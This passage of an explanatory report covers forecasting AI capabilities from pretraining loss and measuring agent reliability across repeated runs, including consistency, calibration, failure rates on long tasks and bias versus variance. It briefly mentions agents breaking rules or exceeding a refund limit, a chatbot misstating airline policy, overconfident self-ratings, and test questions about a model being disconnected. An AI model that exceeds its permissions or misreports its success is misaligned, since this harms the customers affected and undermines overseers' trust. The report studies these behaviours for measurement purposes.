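Even a forecaster who knew all five chances exactly could do no better than forecast 50% for any one model of the middle size, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.25, the same as for a fair coin. But the same forecaster could predict very accurately how many of 1,000 such models would learn the skill.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the two groups were another product of strict scoring. They replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the model's loss on the answer token it predicted worst, averaged over the sums. The models still fell into two groups without a cut-off, so Schaeffer and colleagues' argument doesn't account for this result.

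There is also no single size at which the skill becomes available to every model. Models with one layer never solved the longer sums, however wide they were. When depth was varied at a fixed width, the first successes appeared abruptly at three layers. So there was a real minimum, but it was well below the size at which most models succeeded, and anyone who trained one model of each size would probably have overestimated it.

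Testing this on large language models would mean training each one dozens of times, which is too expensive. Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer to random numbers, and trained the models further. They did this 80 times for each mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near zero because they could not produce an answer in the required format. At 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, the score for guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored at least about as well as guessing. The larger model consistently reached that level with 10% questions.

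For large models, that evidence is only suggestive. The copies shared most of their pretraining, so they differed less than 80 separately trained models would. They differed mostly in how well they handled the answer format, which is easier than the subject knowledge the questions test. Nobody has shown that a frontier model's ability in an area like cybersecurity depends on luck in the same way, but developers who have trained only one model of each size can't rule it out.

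### How often forecasts from loss work

Lourie, Hu and Cho looked for straight lines in the published results of Samir Gadre and colleagues, who had tested models on 46 tasks, many from well-known benchmarks. They found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 tasks, or 39%. On some of the other 28, scores got worse as loss fell, or got better and then worse. On others, scores were very noisy or showed no trend. On the rest, scores stayed flat and then rose steeply, which is the pattern most people mean when they call an ability emergent.

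Changing the text used to measure loss could change which training data looked better. Some of the models had trained on a collection of web text called C4, and others on one called RedPajama. For CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, RedPajama looked better when the researchers measured loss on C4, but C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code, even though the models and their answers were the same.

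OpenAI warns that its own figures have a similar limitation, because loss on computer code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what those models trained on. Comparing models from different companies is even harder, because most developers don't have access to OpenAI's test text and don't split text into tokens the same way. Microsoft did both, according to Mowshowitz, so it could place its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's scale, at 0.819.

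Small differences in the experiment can change the trend too. Ten of the 46 tasks also appear in a study by Ian Magnusson and colleagues, and three of these showed different patterns there. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell irregularly in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean curve in Magnusson and colleagues'. One difference was that Gadre and colleagues gave the models fewer answer options. Magnusson and colleagues' models showed no trend on BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, apparently because their losses were too similar. Gadre and colleagues' models had a wider range of losses and did show a trend.

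The BoolQ case is one reason 39% may understate the share of abilities that can be predicted. Some tasks that show no trend may show one when researchers test a wider range of models. The figure also covers only forecasts made by fitting a straight line after transforming the loss. A steep S-shaped curve counts as irregular, although someone with the right formula and enough points on the curve could extend it.

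In other respects, 39% may be too high. It counts tasks on which existing models lie close to a line, and fitting a line to known results is easier than forecasting unknown ones. A developer also has to choose which tasks' trends to trust before the large model exists. Lourie, Hu and Cho recommend that developers check for a predictable trend on each task and in their own setting, and they accept that better methods may make such forecasts routine.

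### Later training and better prompts

Even a perfect forecast of loss would leave out the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, in which a model attempts tasks and its parameters change to make successful attempts more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. (This is the same Jared Kaplan who led the 2020 study, now Anthropic's chief science officer.)

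IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly identical losses, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Ranking the four models by loss would have put GPT-4.5 first, although it scored 12 points below o3. The effect is smaller for Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

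Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits on loss, and not to go below each limit until they can monitor their models better. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

Pachocki describes reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and prompting as ways to draw out abilities that a model already has after pretraining. For example, GPT-4 could make good use of written-out reasoning, and OpenAI then trained later models to use it deliberately. On this view, loss predicts what a model could do, and work after pretraining determines how much of that it does in practice. The view is hard to test, because failing to draw out an ability doesn't show that the model lacks it.

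A model's measured capabilities also depend on the test conditions. In an example from Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, a model failed an addition in one wording and solved it in another, with no extra training. Allowing more attempts has a similar effect. If a model has a 33% chance of producing a correct five-token answer, it has an 86% chance of producing at least one in five independent attempts, and a program that recognizes correct answers can pick it out. A forecast of 33% could therefore be accurate for a single attempt but far too low for a user with such a program.

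Some evidence suggests that recent progress depends on test conditions. Epoch AI examined four measures for a change of pace and found a speed-up in all but one. The exception was based on WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such tight limits. A forecaster could allow for this possibility by stating the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts along with the score.

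### A trend that changed slope in 2026

The decline in OpenAI's loss figures also sped up unexpectedly in 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, plotted the figures for 13 models against time in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the lines, and METR now gives a range of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

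A forecaster who extended the old line in February would have been off by about 0.10 in loss nine months later, which is more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Pachocki expects the next new abilities at a loss of 0.70. Reaching that level from 0.76 would take 2.7 years at the old pace but less than five months at the new one.

This doesn't refute the formula for forecasting loss, because the formula relates loss to parameters and text, while Cotra and Denain plotted loss against calendar date. Extending a trend over time also requires forecasting how much a company will spend and what its researchers will discover, and either can change while the formula still holds.

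In a footnote, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and in smaller part to AI systems that helped with the work. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) gives a similar but more specific explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw thinks METR should have treated this as the default explanation. It is plausible, and it would make the new slope a poor guide to the next few years, because a company can catch up only once. But it relies on public hints and guesses about which model was which.

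The change may also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that its figures may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the measurement may account for the curve's shape, and OpenAI concedes that its test text is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration. The change in tokens is an especially weak explanation because it happened almost two years before the slope changed.

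Anthropic's losses, which Kaplan published in December, offer a partial check. According to Techkoll, METR thinks these losses also fell faster in 2026, but that the speedup is less clear than in OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's losses had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's were nearly flat. The two companies measure loss on different texts, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared.

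METR found no matching speedup in two overall measures of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and its own index. Three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance to reason at length, and that progress in this can raise scores while loss hardly changes.

The ability trend also changed slope, but at a different time from the loss trend. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, points out that the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's models accounted for the change, and Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat in 2024, and the acceleration in loss came two years later, so someone who watched only one of the two measures would have missed the acceleration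 in the other.

### Suddenness and unpredictability

Suddenness describes the shape of a curve, which depends on what a researcher plots and which models they include. Scores for the same five-token answers rise steadily if the researcher counts correct tokens, but steeply if only fully correct answers count. The two largest versions of GPT-3 differ in size by a factor of 13, so a score that rises gradually over that range will look like a jump if nobody trains a model in between.

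Unpredictability describes how badly a forecaster with certain information will do, and it neither implies sudden change nor follows from it. Exact-match scores can jump and still be easy to forecast for someone who measures performance on individual tokens. In Gadre and colleagues' results, CommonsenseQA scores drifted up and down without any sudden change, and anyone who extended a rise would have got the direction wrong. METR's fitted line bends in February 2026 but has no break, and extending the earlier part gave a poor forecast.

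Abruptness and unpredictability also call for different precautions. If a change is gradual but hard to forecast, a developer can catch it by testing often during training and after each update. Frequent testing is less useful when an ability appears between tests, but a developer with a good forecast can prepare safeguards beforehand. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before the breakthroughs of 2026. The change was not gradual, however, and the company had no forecast of the loss at which the breakthroughs would begin.

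## Measuring reliability across repeated runs

A developer can correctly forecast that a new model will score 70% on a benchmark without knowing whether it will get the same result when given the same task twice. Once the model exists, anyone can test this by running the task again. There are several ways to summarize the results, and different ones can rank two agents with the same average score in opposite orders.

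### Why identical requests get different answers

The most obvious cause of differences between repeated runs is the random choice of tokens, which is also the easiest to control. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that a random number generator repeats its sequence whenever it starts from the same seed.

A temperature of zero removes the random draw, but answers can still differ. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from an AI company, reports sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. Of the 1,000 responses, 80 were distinct. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

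Rounding can make a language model's output differ between runs of the same prompt, because it makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because it keeps too few digits to store the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab found that the order changes in language models because the software divides up its sums differently depending on the size of the batch, the set of requests that the server processes together. The cause is not, as many people assume, that a chip's many cores finish at unpredictable times. The lab ran the same multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip and got exactly the same result each time.

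*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) also cites a finding that the type and number of chips, and the format in which they store numbers, change the answers and accuracy of reasoning models even without random sampling. More precise formats reduce this variation, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that they don't guarantee identical results. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) says the variation can be large enough to invalidate a benchmark evaluation that ignores it.

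Thinking Machines Lab solved the batch problem by making the software add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The fix also made the software slower. In a test on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

An agent's behavior can also vary for reasons outside the model. It may retrieve a different passage of the refund policy, a database query may time out, or an item may sell out between two runs. Hydari and Iqbal point out that when the retrieved passage changes, the model isn't really receiving the same input again. They suggest recording the retrieved text and the tools' responses so that a developer can replay them. Replaying them helps the developer find the cause of a failure, but a shop that wants to know how often customers will get different results should let the retrieved text and the tools' responses vary as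 they normally do.

### Two agents that succeed 60% of the time

Let p be an agent's chance of success on a particular task, and suppose its runs are independent. Three common measures are averages over tasks:

- pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds: 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed: p^k
- outcome consistency: (2p − 1)²

Outcome consistency is 1 for a task that always ends the same way and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. It equals twice the chance that two runs end the same way, minus 1.

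Suppose a shop tests two agents on ten tasks. Agent A always succeeds on the same six and always fails on the other four. Agent B has a 60% chance of success on every task.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| pass@5 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| pass^5 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

Agent B is much better if a program can recognize a correct answer, as when software tests check code. Agent A is usually better for handling refunds, because the shop can learn which four kinds of request agent A gets wrong and send those to a person, while agent B could fail on any customer's request.

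Agent A's perfect consistency score counts the four tasks it never solves. The agent that refuses every refund would also score 1, so consistency means little without the success rate. pass^k doesn't have this problem because only successes raise it.

In practice, researchers don't know p and have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the usual estimate is the share of all groups of k runs that contain only successes. With eight successes in ten runs, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.47. Cubing the observed success rate of 0.8 gives 0.51, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average.

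A similar shortcut inflates consistency. If researchers run each task K times and put the observed success rate into the formula, the expected result is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

For agent B and five runs, this is 0.04 + 0.192, or about 0.23, nearly six times the true value of 0.04. Five runs can split no more evenly than three to two, which scores 0.04, so agent B's measured consistency can never fall below the true value.

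The inflation is easy to correct. Five independent runs compress the consistency scale from 0–1 to 0.2–1, so subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.8 recovers the true figure. Rankings stay the same on average. Rabanser and colleagues used five runs and the uncorrected formula, so a consistency of 0.6 in their results corresponds to about 0.5. Because the correction lowers scores, it would strengthen their finding that agents are inconsistent.

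### What makes computer-use agents unreliable

The gap between pass@k and pass^k can be large for real agents. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing, using OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop software. An agent based on GPT-5 attempted each task ten times. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time, so on about 42% of the tasks it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

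To test the effect of randomness, the researchers first ran three smaller models at a temperature of zero, with software that gives the same result for any batch size. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. Removing randomness can make an agent repeat a bad choice as well as a good one. The runs also still differed. OpenCUA solved 25.9% of tasks on average but only 18.0% in all three runs, so something other than the choice of tokens was varying.

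They then tested three stronger models under different conditions. The figures are again the share of tasks solved in all of three runs:

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45% | 61% | 36% |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen | 42% | 56% | 36% |
| Clearer instructions | 58% | 67% | 38% |
| Up to five retries without specific feedback | 56% | 67% | 50% |
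| Up to five retries with an explanation of what was wrong | 63% | 71% | 63% |

Ambiguous instructions apparently caused much of GPT-5's unreliability. If a request has several reasonable readings and the benchmark accepts only one, an agent that chooses a different reading each time will look erratic. Clearer instructions helped GPT-5 about as much as retries without specific feedback.

These gains are probably larger than a shop could expect. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues wrote the clearer instructions with the help of the program that scores the tasks, and the simulated user who explained the mistakes also had information from the scoring. Real customers have no such program, but they usually know what they want, so an agent that asked them could get some of the same benefit.

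Reusing a plan had mixed results. The researchers extracted a plan from earlier runs, gave it to the agent for the next ones, and then refined it. With clearer instructions throughout, GPT-5's share rose from 58% to 62% with the first plan and 65% with the refined one. Claude's fell from 67% to 63%, then rose to 66%. The researchers suspect that Claude's plans were based on incomplete feedback because its preference for writing code made its runs harder to analyse.

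### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues treat getting the same result twice as only one part of reliability. They looked for principles shared by aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people, and settled on four dimensions of reliability with twelve measures. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
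|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)², using observed success rates |
| | Types of action | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often the agent takes each type of action |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps one must change to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean for cost, time and similar quantities |
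| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools sometimes fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and field names change |
| | Prompt | The same ratio when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate |
| | Discrimination | AUROC, the chance that a success has a higher confidence than a failure |
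| | Brier | 1 minus the Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of violations, counting only tasks that have one |

The three robustness ratios have a maximum of 1, so an agent gets no extra credit for doing better under difficult conditions.

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety is scored separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and the average severity of violations. Rabanser and colleagues credit this formula to Kaplan and Garrick, who objected to reducing risk to such a product. An agent that commits minor violations (severity 0.25) on 40% of tasks gets a safety score of 0.90, and so does one that commits the most serious kind (severity 1) on 10%. A shop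 would want to tell these two agents apart, so the separate figures for compliance and severity are more useful than the combined score.

Another approach, proposed for banks in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), is to deny approval to any agent that fails a safety minimum, even if its average performance is high. The paper defines reliability as assurance that an agent will stay within intended bounds. By this definition, agent B could be reliable if its failures were harmless and stayed within its permissions. Agent A would not be if it exceeded its refund limit, even on a task it solved. An approval also depends on the exact set-up and can lapse when the bank updates the model or gives the agent a new tool.

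### Confidence stated after a task

Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" narrowly, to mean how well an agent can tell whether it has just succeeded. After the agent finishes a task, they show it the full record of its work and ask it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The agent therefore has far more information than someone forecasting before the task begins. Its rating comes too late to help a shop decide whether to give the agent a request, but it can help the shop decide which finished requests a person should check.

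Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks and succeed on seven. One outputs a confidence of 0.7 for every task. The other outputs 0.9 for each success and 0.6 for each failure.

| Measure | Always says 0.7 | Says 0.9 or 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between confidence and success rate (0 is best) | 0 | 0.25 |
| AUROC (1 is best) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score (0 is best) | 0.21 | 0.115 |

The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer can't use its ratings to identify which three tasks to check. The second agent succeeds every time it gives a rating of 0.9 and fails every time it gives 0.6, so its ratings separate successes from failures perfectly. It is badly calibrated, with an average gap between rating and success rate of 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25, but it has the better Brier score, which takes both calibration and separation into account.

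The second agent's problem is also easier to fix. A shop with a record of past results could learn to read 0.9 as success and 0.6 as failure. The first agent's ratings are all the same, so no such adjustment could make them useful for choosing what to check.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident. On *τ-bench*, however, every agent was still overconfident, most of them severely. Discrimination on *τ-bench* improved in newer models, but from a very low level. For most models, checking the least confident answers first would have been no better than checking answers at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models could identify their failures to some extent, but newer models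 were not noticeably better at it and some were worse.

Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. Rabanser and colleagues argue that calibration tests would have detected the problem. Such tests might have shown that the chatbot was overconfident in general, but a warning about this particular answer would have required discrimination, meaning lower confidence in this answer than in its correct ones.

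They chose self-ratings because users of commercial models generally can't see the model's internal probabilities. They rejected having a separate model review the record because it adds delay and cost, though the cost could be worthwhile for a shop that pays large refunds.

### Which measures improved

Rabanser and colleagues tested the 15 models, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, on 165 GAIA tasks and 26 *τ-bench* airline tasks. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but they excluded 24 in which other researchers had found errors. This improved the agents' measured calibration in particular, because an agent that is rightly confident looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

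Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on *τ-bench* and barely at all on GAIA. One likely reason is that agents on *τ-bench* use a small set of tools in a closed simulation, while agents on GAIA use the open web, where one different search can change the rest of the run.

Outcome consistency was low for all models. Agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. Their use of computing resources also varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. Another possibility is that weaker models fail the same tasks every time, which counts as consistency. The researchers give this explanation for some models that became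 more consistent on harder GAIA tasks.

Most models were robust to simulated faults in 20% of their tool calls and to changes in data format. Surprisingly, many did worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions as a hurried user might, with abbreviations and typing errors. The drop was small for most of the leading models on *τ-bench* but pronounced for several models on GAIA. Scores under faults may be high partly because the simulated faults often cleared when the agent tried again.

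Newer models also broke fewer rules on *τ-bench*, and serious violations were rare. GPT-4o judged the violations, so some of these results depend on how reliable its judgments are.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. The two benchmarks cover few of the jobs agents do, and each model worked with only one set of supporting software per benchmark. The choice of measures and their weights is partly subjective. A temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the setting that gives the best accuracy. Users can't change the reasoning models' temperature, so those models ran at their providers' default settings, and comparisons with other models may partly reflect that difference. The *τ-bench* results are also less certain than the number of runs suggests, because repeating the same 26 tasks five times provides little evidence about other kinds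 of request.

High consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be nearly useless. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend choosing and weighting the measures to suit the job.

### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

One objection to measuring reliability separately is that better models will be reliable anyway. A model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and if it always states 100% confidence, it is also perfectly calibrated.

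Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy. Agents are still far from that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder ones. Until agents reach perfect accuracy, two with the same score can differ in ways that matter, as agents A and B do.

The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, at least for outcome consistency. If an agent's average success rate is a, its consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². An agent that succeeds 60% of the time can have a consistency anywhere from 0.04 to 1. At 90% the minimum is 0.64, and at 99% it is 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but as accuracy rises above 50%, the range of possible consistency values narrows.

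Even so, the two kinds of agent still differ when their average success rate is 99%. Suppose one agent always fails on 1% of tasks, and another has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt at any task. If each task comes up 100 times, the first agent will handle 99% of the tasks correctly every time, but the second will do so for only 37%. A shop that handles thousands of similar requests would notice this difference. The failures would also affect its customers differently, since the first agent would repeatedly fail the same few kinds of customer.

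Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

### Failure rates on longer tasks

Agents fail more often on longer tasks, and several researchers have tried to describe how quickly success declines. METR measures an agent's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the agent completes half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a person to complete.

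In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work in the task. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, with the time horizon h as its half-life:

chance of success on a task of length t = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a horizon of 10 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 3.2 hours, 90% of the time on tasks of 1.5 hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes. If horizons double every seven months, as Ord assumed, agents' 80% horizon would reach 10 hours about 11 months later, and their 99% horizon would reach it more than three and a half years later.

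One rationale is that longer tasks have more steps, and a mistake at any step could end the attempt. This would be a poor description of an agent that can notice and repair its mistakes.

Later analyses suggested that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) describes work by Hamilton, who fitted curves of the form e^(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale. The risk is constant if κ is 1 and falls if κ is smaller. Hamilton's estimates of κ were between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord changed his mind in 2026 and concluded that agents' failure rates probably do fall. With κ at 0.7, the agent with a 10-hour horizon would reach 80% success only on tasks of about 2 hours or less, but would succeed on 32% of 20-hour tasks, compared with 25% if the risk were constant.

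Zhao objects that a success curve can't show this, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose the risk is constant within every task, but the agent's half-life is 2 hours on half the tasks and 50 hours on the rest. Its average success falls by about a quarter, to 74%, over the first two hours of task length, but by only 4% between 10 and 12 hours, from 45% to 43%. The risk seems to fall sharply because the hard tasks account for most of the early failures, and nearly all the successes on long tasks are on easy ones.

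Repeated runs can help distinguish the explanations. If the risk is constant within each task, succeeding twice on a 5-hour task is as likely as succeeding once on a 10-hour task of the same difficulty. So pass^2 at 5 hours should equal the ordinary success rate at 10 hours, even when difficulty varies across tasks. In the example, both are 45%. Pass^2 at 5 hours should be lower than the 10-hour success rate if the risk falls during a task, and higher if it rises.

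METR's data suggest a rising risk, if anything. Under a constant risk, the horizon for succeeding four times out of four should be a quarter of the ordinary one, so an ordinary horizon of 10 hours would become 2.5 hours. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which the horizon shrank by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4 on average, which would leave more than 4 of the 10 hours. Another analysis, by Nguyen and Fithian, found that repeated runs of a task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. On these tasks, agents were more like agent A than they would be under a constant risk.

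Zhao's own estimates for five frontier models in METR's first data release were inconsistent with a constant or falling average risk. In a later release, whether this held depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The estimates also rest on assumptions that the data can't verify, such as that runs of the same task are independent. Runs launched together may share a server problem, which makes their outcomes more alike and can look like a rising risk, so Zhao compared runs from different batches.

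Even if the estimates are right, they may not show that agents get worse as they work. Human time may be a poor measure of how hard a task is for an agent, in which case agents would always fail some short tasks and always complete some long ones. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the length of the same task, for instance by asking an agent to process 5, 10 and 20 nearly identical refunds and recording where each attempt goes wrong.

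## Consistent errors and random errors

When an agent fails a task five times out of five, pass^k and outcome consistency record the failures but not whether the agent made the same mistake each time. A refund agent that always applies last year's returns policy has a single fault, which can be found and corrected. If the agent instead invents a new policy in every conversation, there is no single fault to find, but running it several times and comparing the answers may expose the problem.

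Statisticians call consistent error "bias" and random error "variance". Bias is the distance between a system's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its individual answers scatter around that average.

### One question, four options

Take a multiple-choice question with four options, of which the first is correct. Write each answer as a list of four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, so that the target is (1, 0, 0, 0). The squared error of an answer is the sum of its squared differences from the target, which is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one. Over many runs, the average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

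total error = bias² + variance

Bias² is the squared distance from the average answer to the target, and variance is the average squared distance from the individual answers to their average. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use the split to define error-incoherence:

error-incoherence = variance / total error

A value of 0 means that all the error is bias, and a value near 1 means that nearly all of it is variance.

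Suppose a "scattered" model picks the right option 40% of the time and each of the three wrong options 20% of the time. Its average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), so bias² is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48. It is wrong 60% of the time, so the total error is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the variance is the remaining 0.72. The table compares it with a "fixed" model that always picks the same wrong option, and a "two-answer" model that is also right 40% of the time but otherwise picks the same wrong option.

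| Model | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Most common answer over many runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2 | 0 | 0 | Wrong |
| Scattered | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 | Right |
| Two-answer | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.4 | Wrong |

A plurality vote, which takes the most common answer across runs, makes the scattered model more accurate. Three runs raise its accuracy only from 40% to 45%, if ties are broken at random, but 100 runs raise it to about 99%. Voting doesn't change the fixed model's accuracy, and it makes the two-answer model less accurate because that model's most common answer is wrong.

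A model can have high error-incoherence on a question even if it always gives the same wrong answer when it errs, so the metric doesn't measure how much wrong answers differ from one another. If such a model is right with probability p, then bias² is 2(1 − p)² and variance is 2p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is variance as a share of their sum, which is p. A model that is right 99% of the time and makes the same mistake the other 1% therefore scores 0.99.

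### When voting helps

On hard questions, models often behave like the two-answer model. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) collected 64 answers per question from each of two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Majority voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Overall accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting helped a lot on a few questions.

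Agreement between runs did not reliably identify those questions. On the questions where Qwen's answers agreed most, its most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, little better than guessing.

Another way to see the limit is to count how many independent votes a set of attempts is worth. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses the formula

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

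where N is the number of attempts and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 independent ones, and no number of attempts is worth more than 3.3.

Polling several different models helps only if they make different mistakes, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) looked at trivia and science questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 extra samples. When Qwen2.5-14B did this, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.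 Multiple-choice questions probably make shared errors more common, because they offer only a few wrong options and one is often more tempting than the others.

### The Hot Mess experiments

Hägele and colleagues studied whether the consistent or the random part of the error would dominate as AI systems become more capable. Their paper's title comes from an earlier essay in which co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. The team did most of the work through a fellowship programme at Anthropic in the summer of 2025.

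They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, with at least 30 samples per question or task. The main tests were:

- GPQA and MMLU, two sets of multiple-choice questions, the second on general knowledge;
- SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs real software and a set of automatic tests checks the result;
- questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

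For GPQA and MMLU, the 30 samples came from three runs with each of ten sets of example questions in the prompt. The variance therefore includes the effects of both chance and changing the examples. The main results use a logarithmic measure of error, but squared error gave similar patterns.

On SWE-bench, they compared each repair's test results with a perfect record, in which every test passes. For a single test, error-incoherence again equals the pass rate. A test that the agent fails on every run counts as pure bias, even if the agent wrote different broken code each time. So the measure can treat quite varied behaviour as consistent, and the reverse.

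### Longer reasoning

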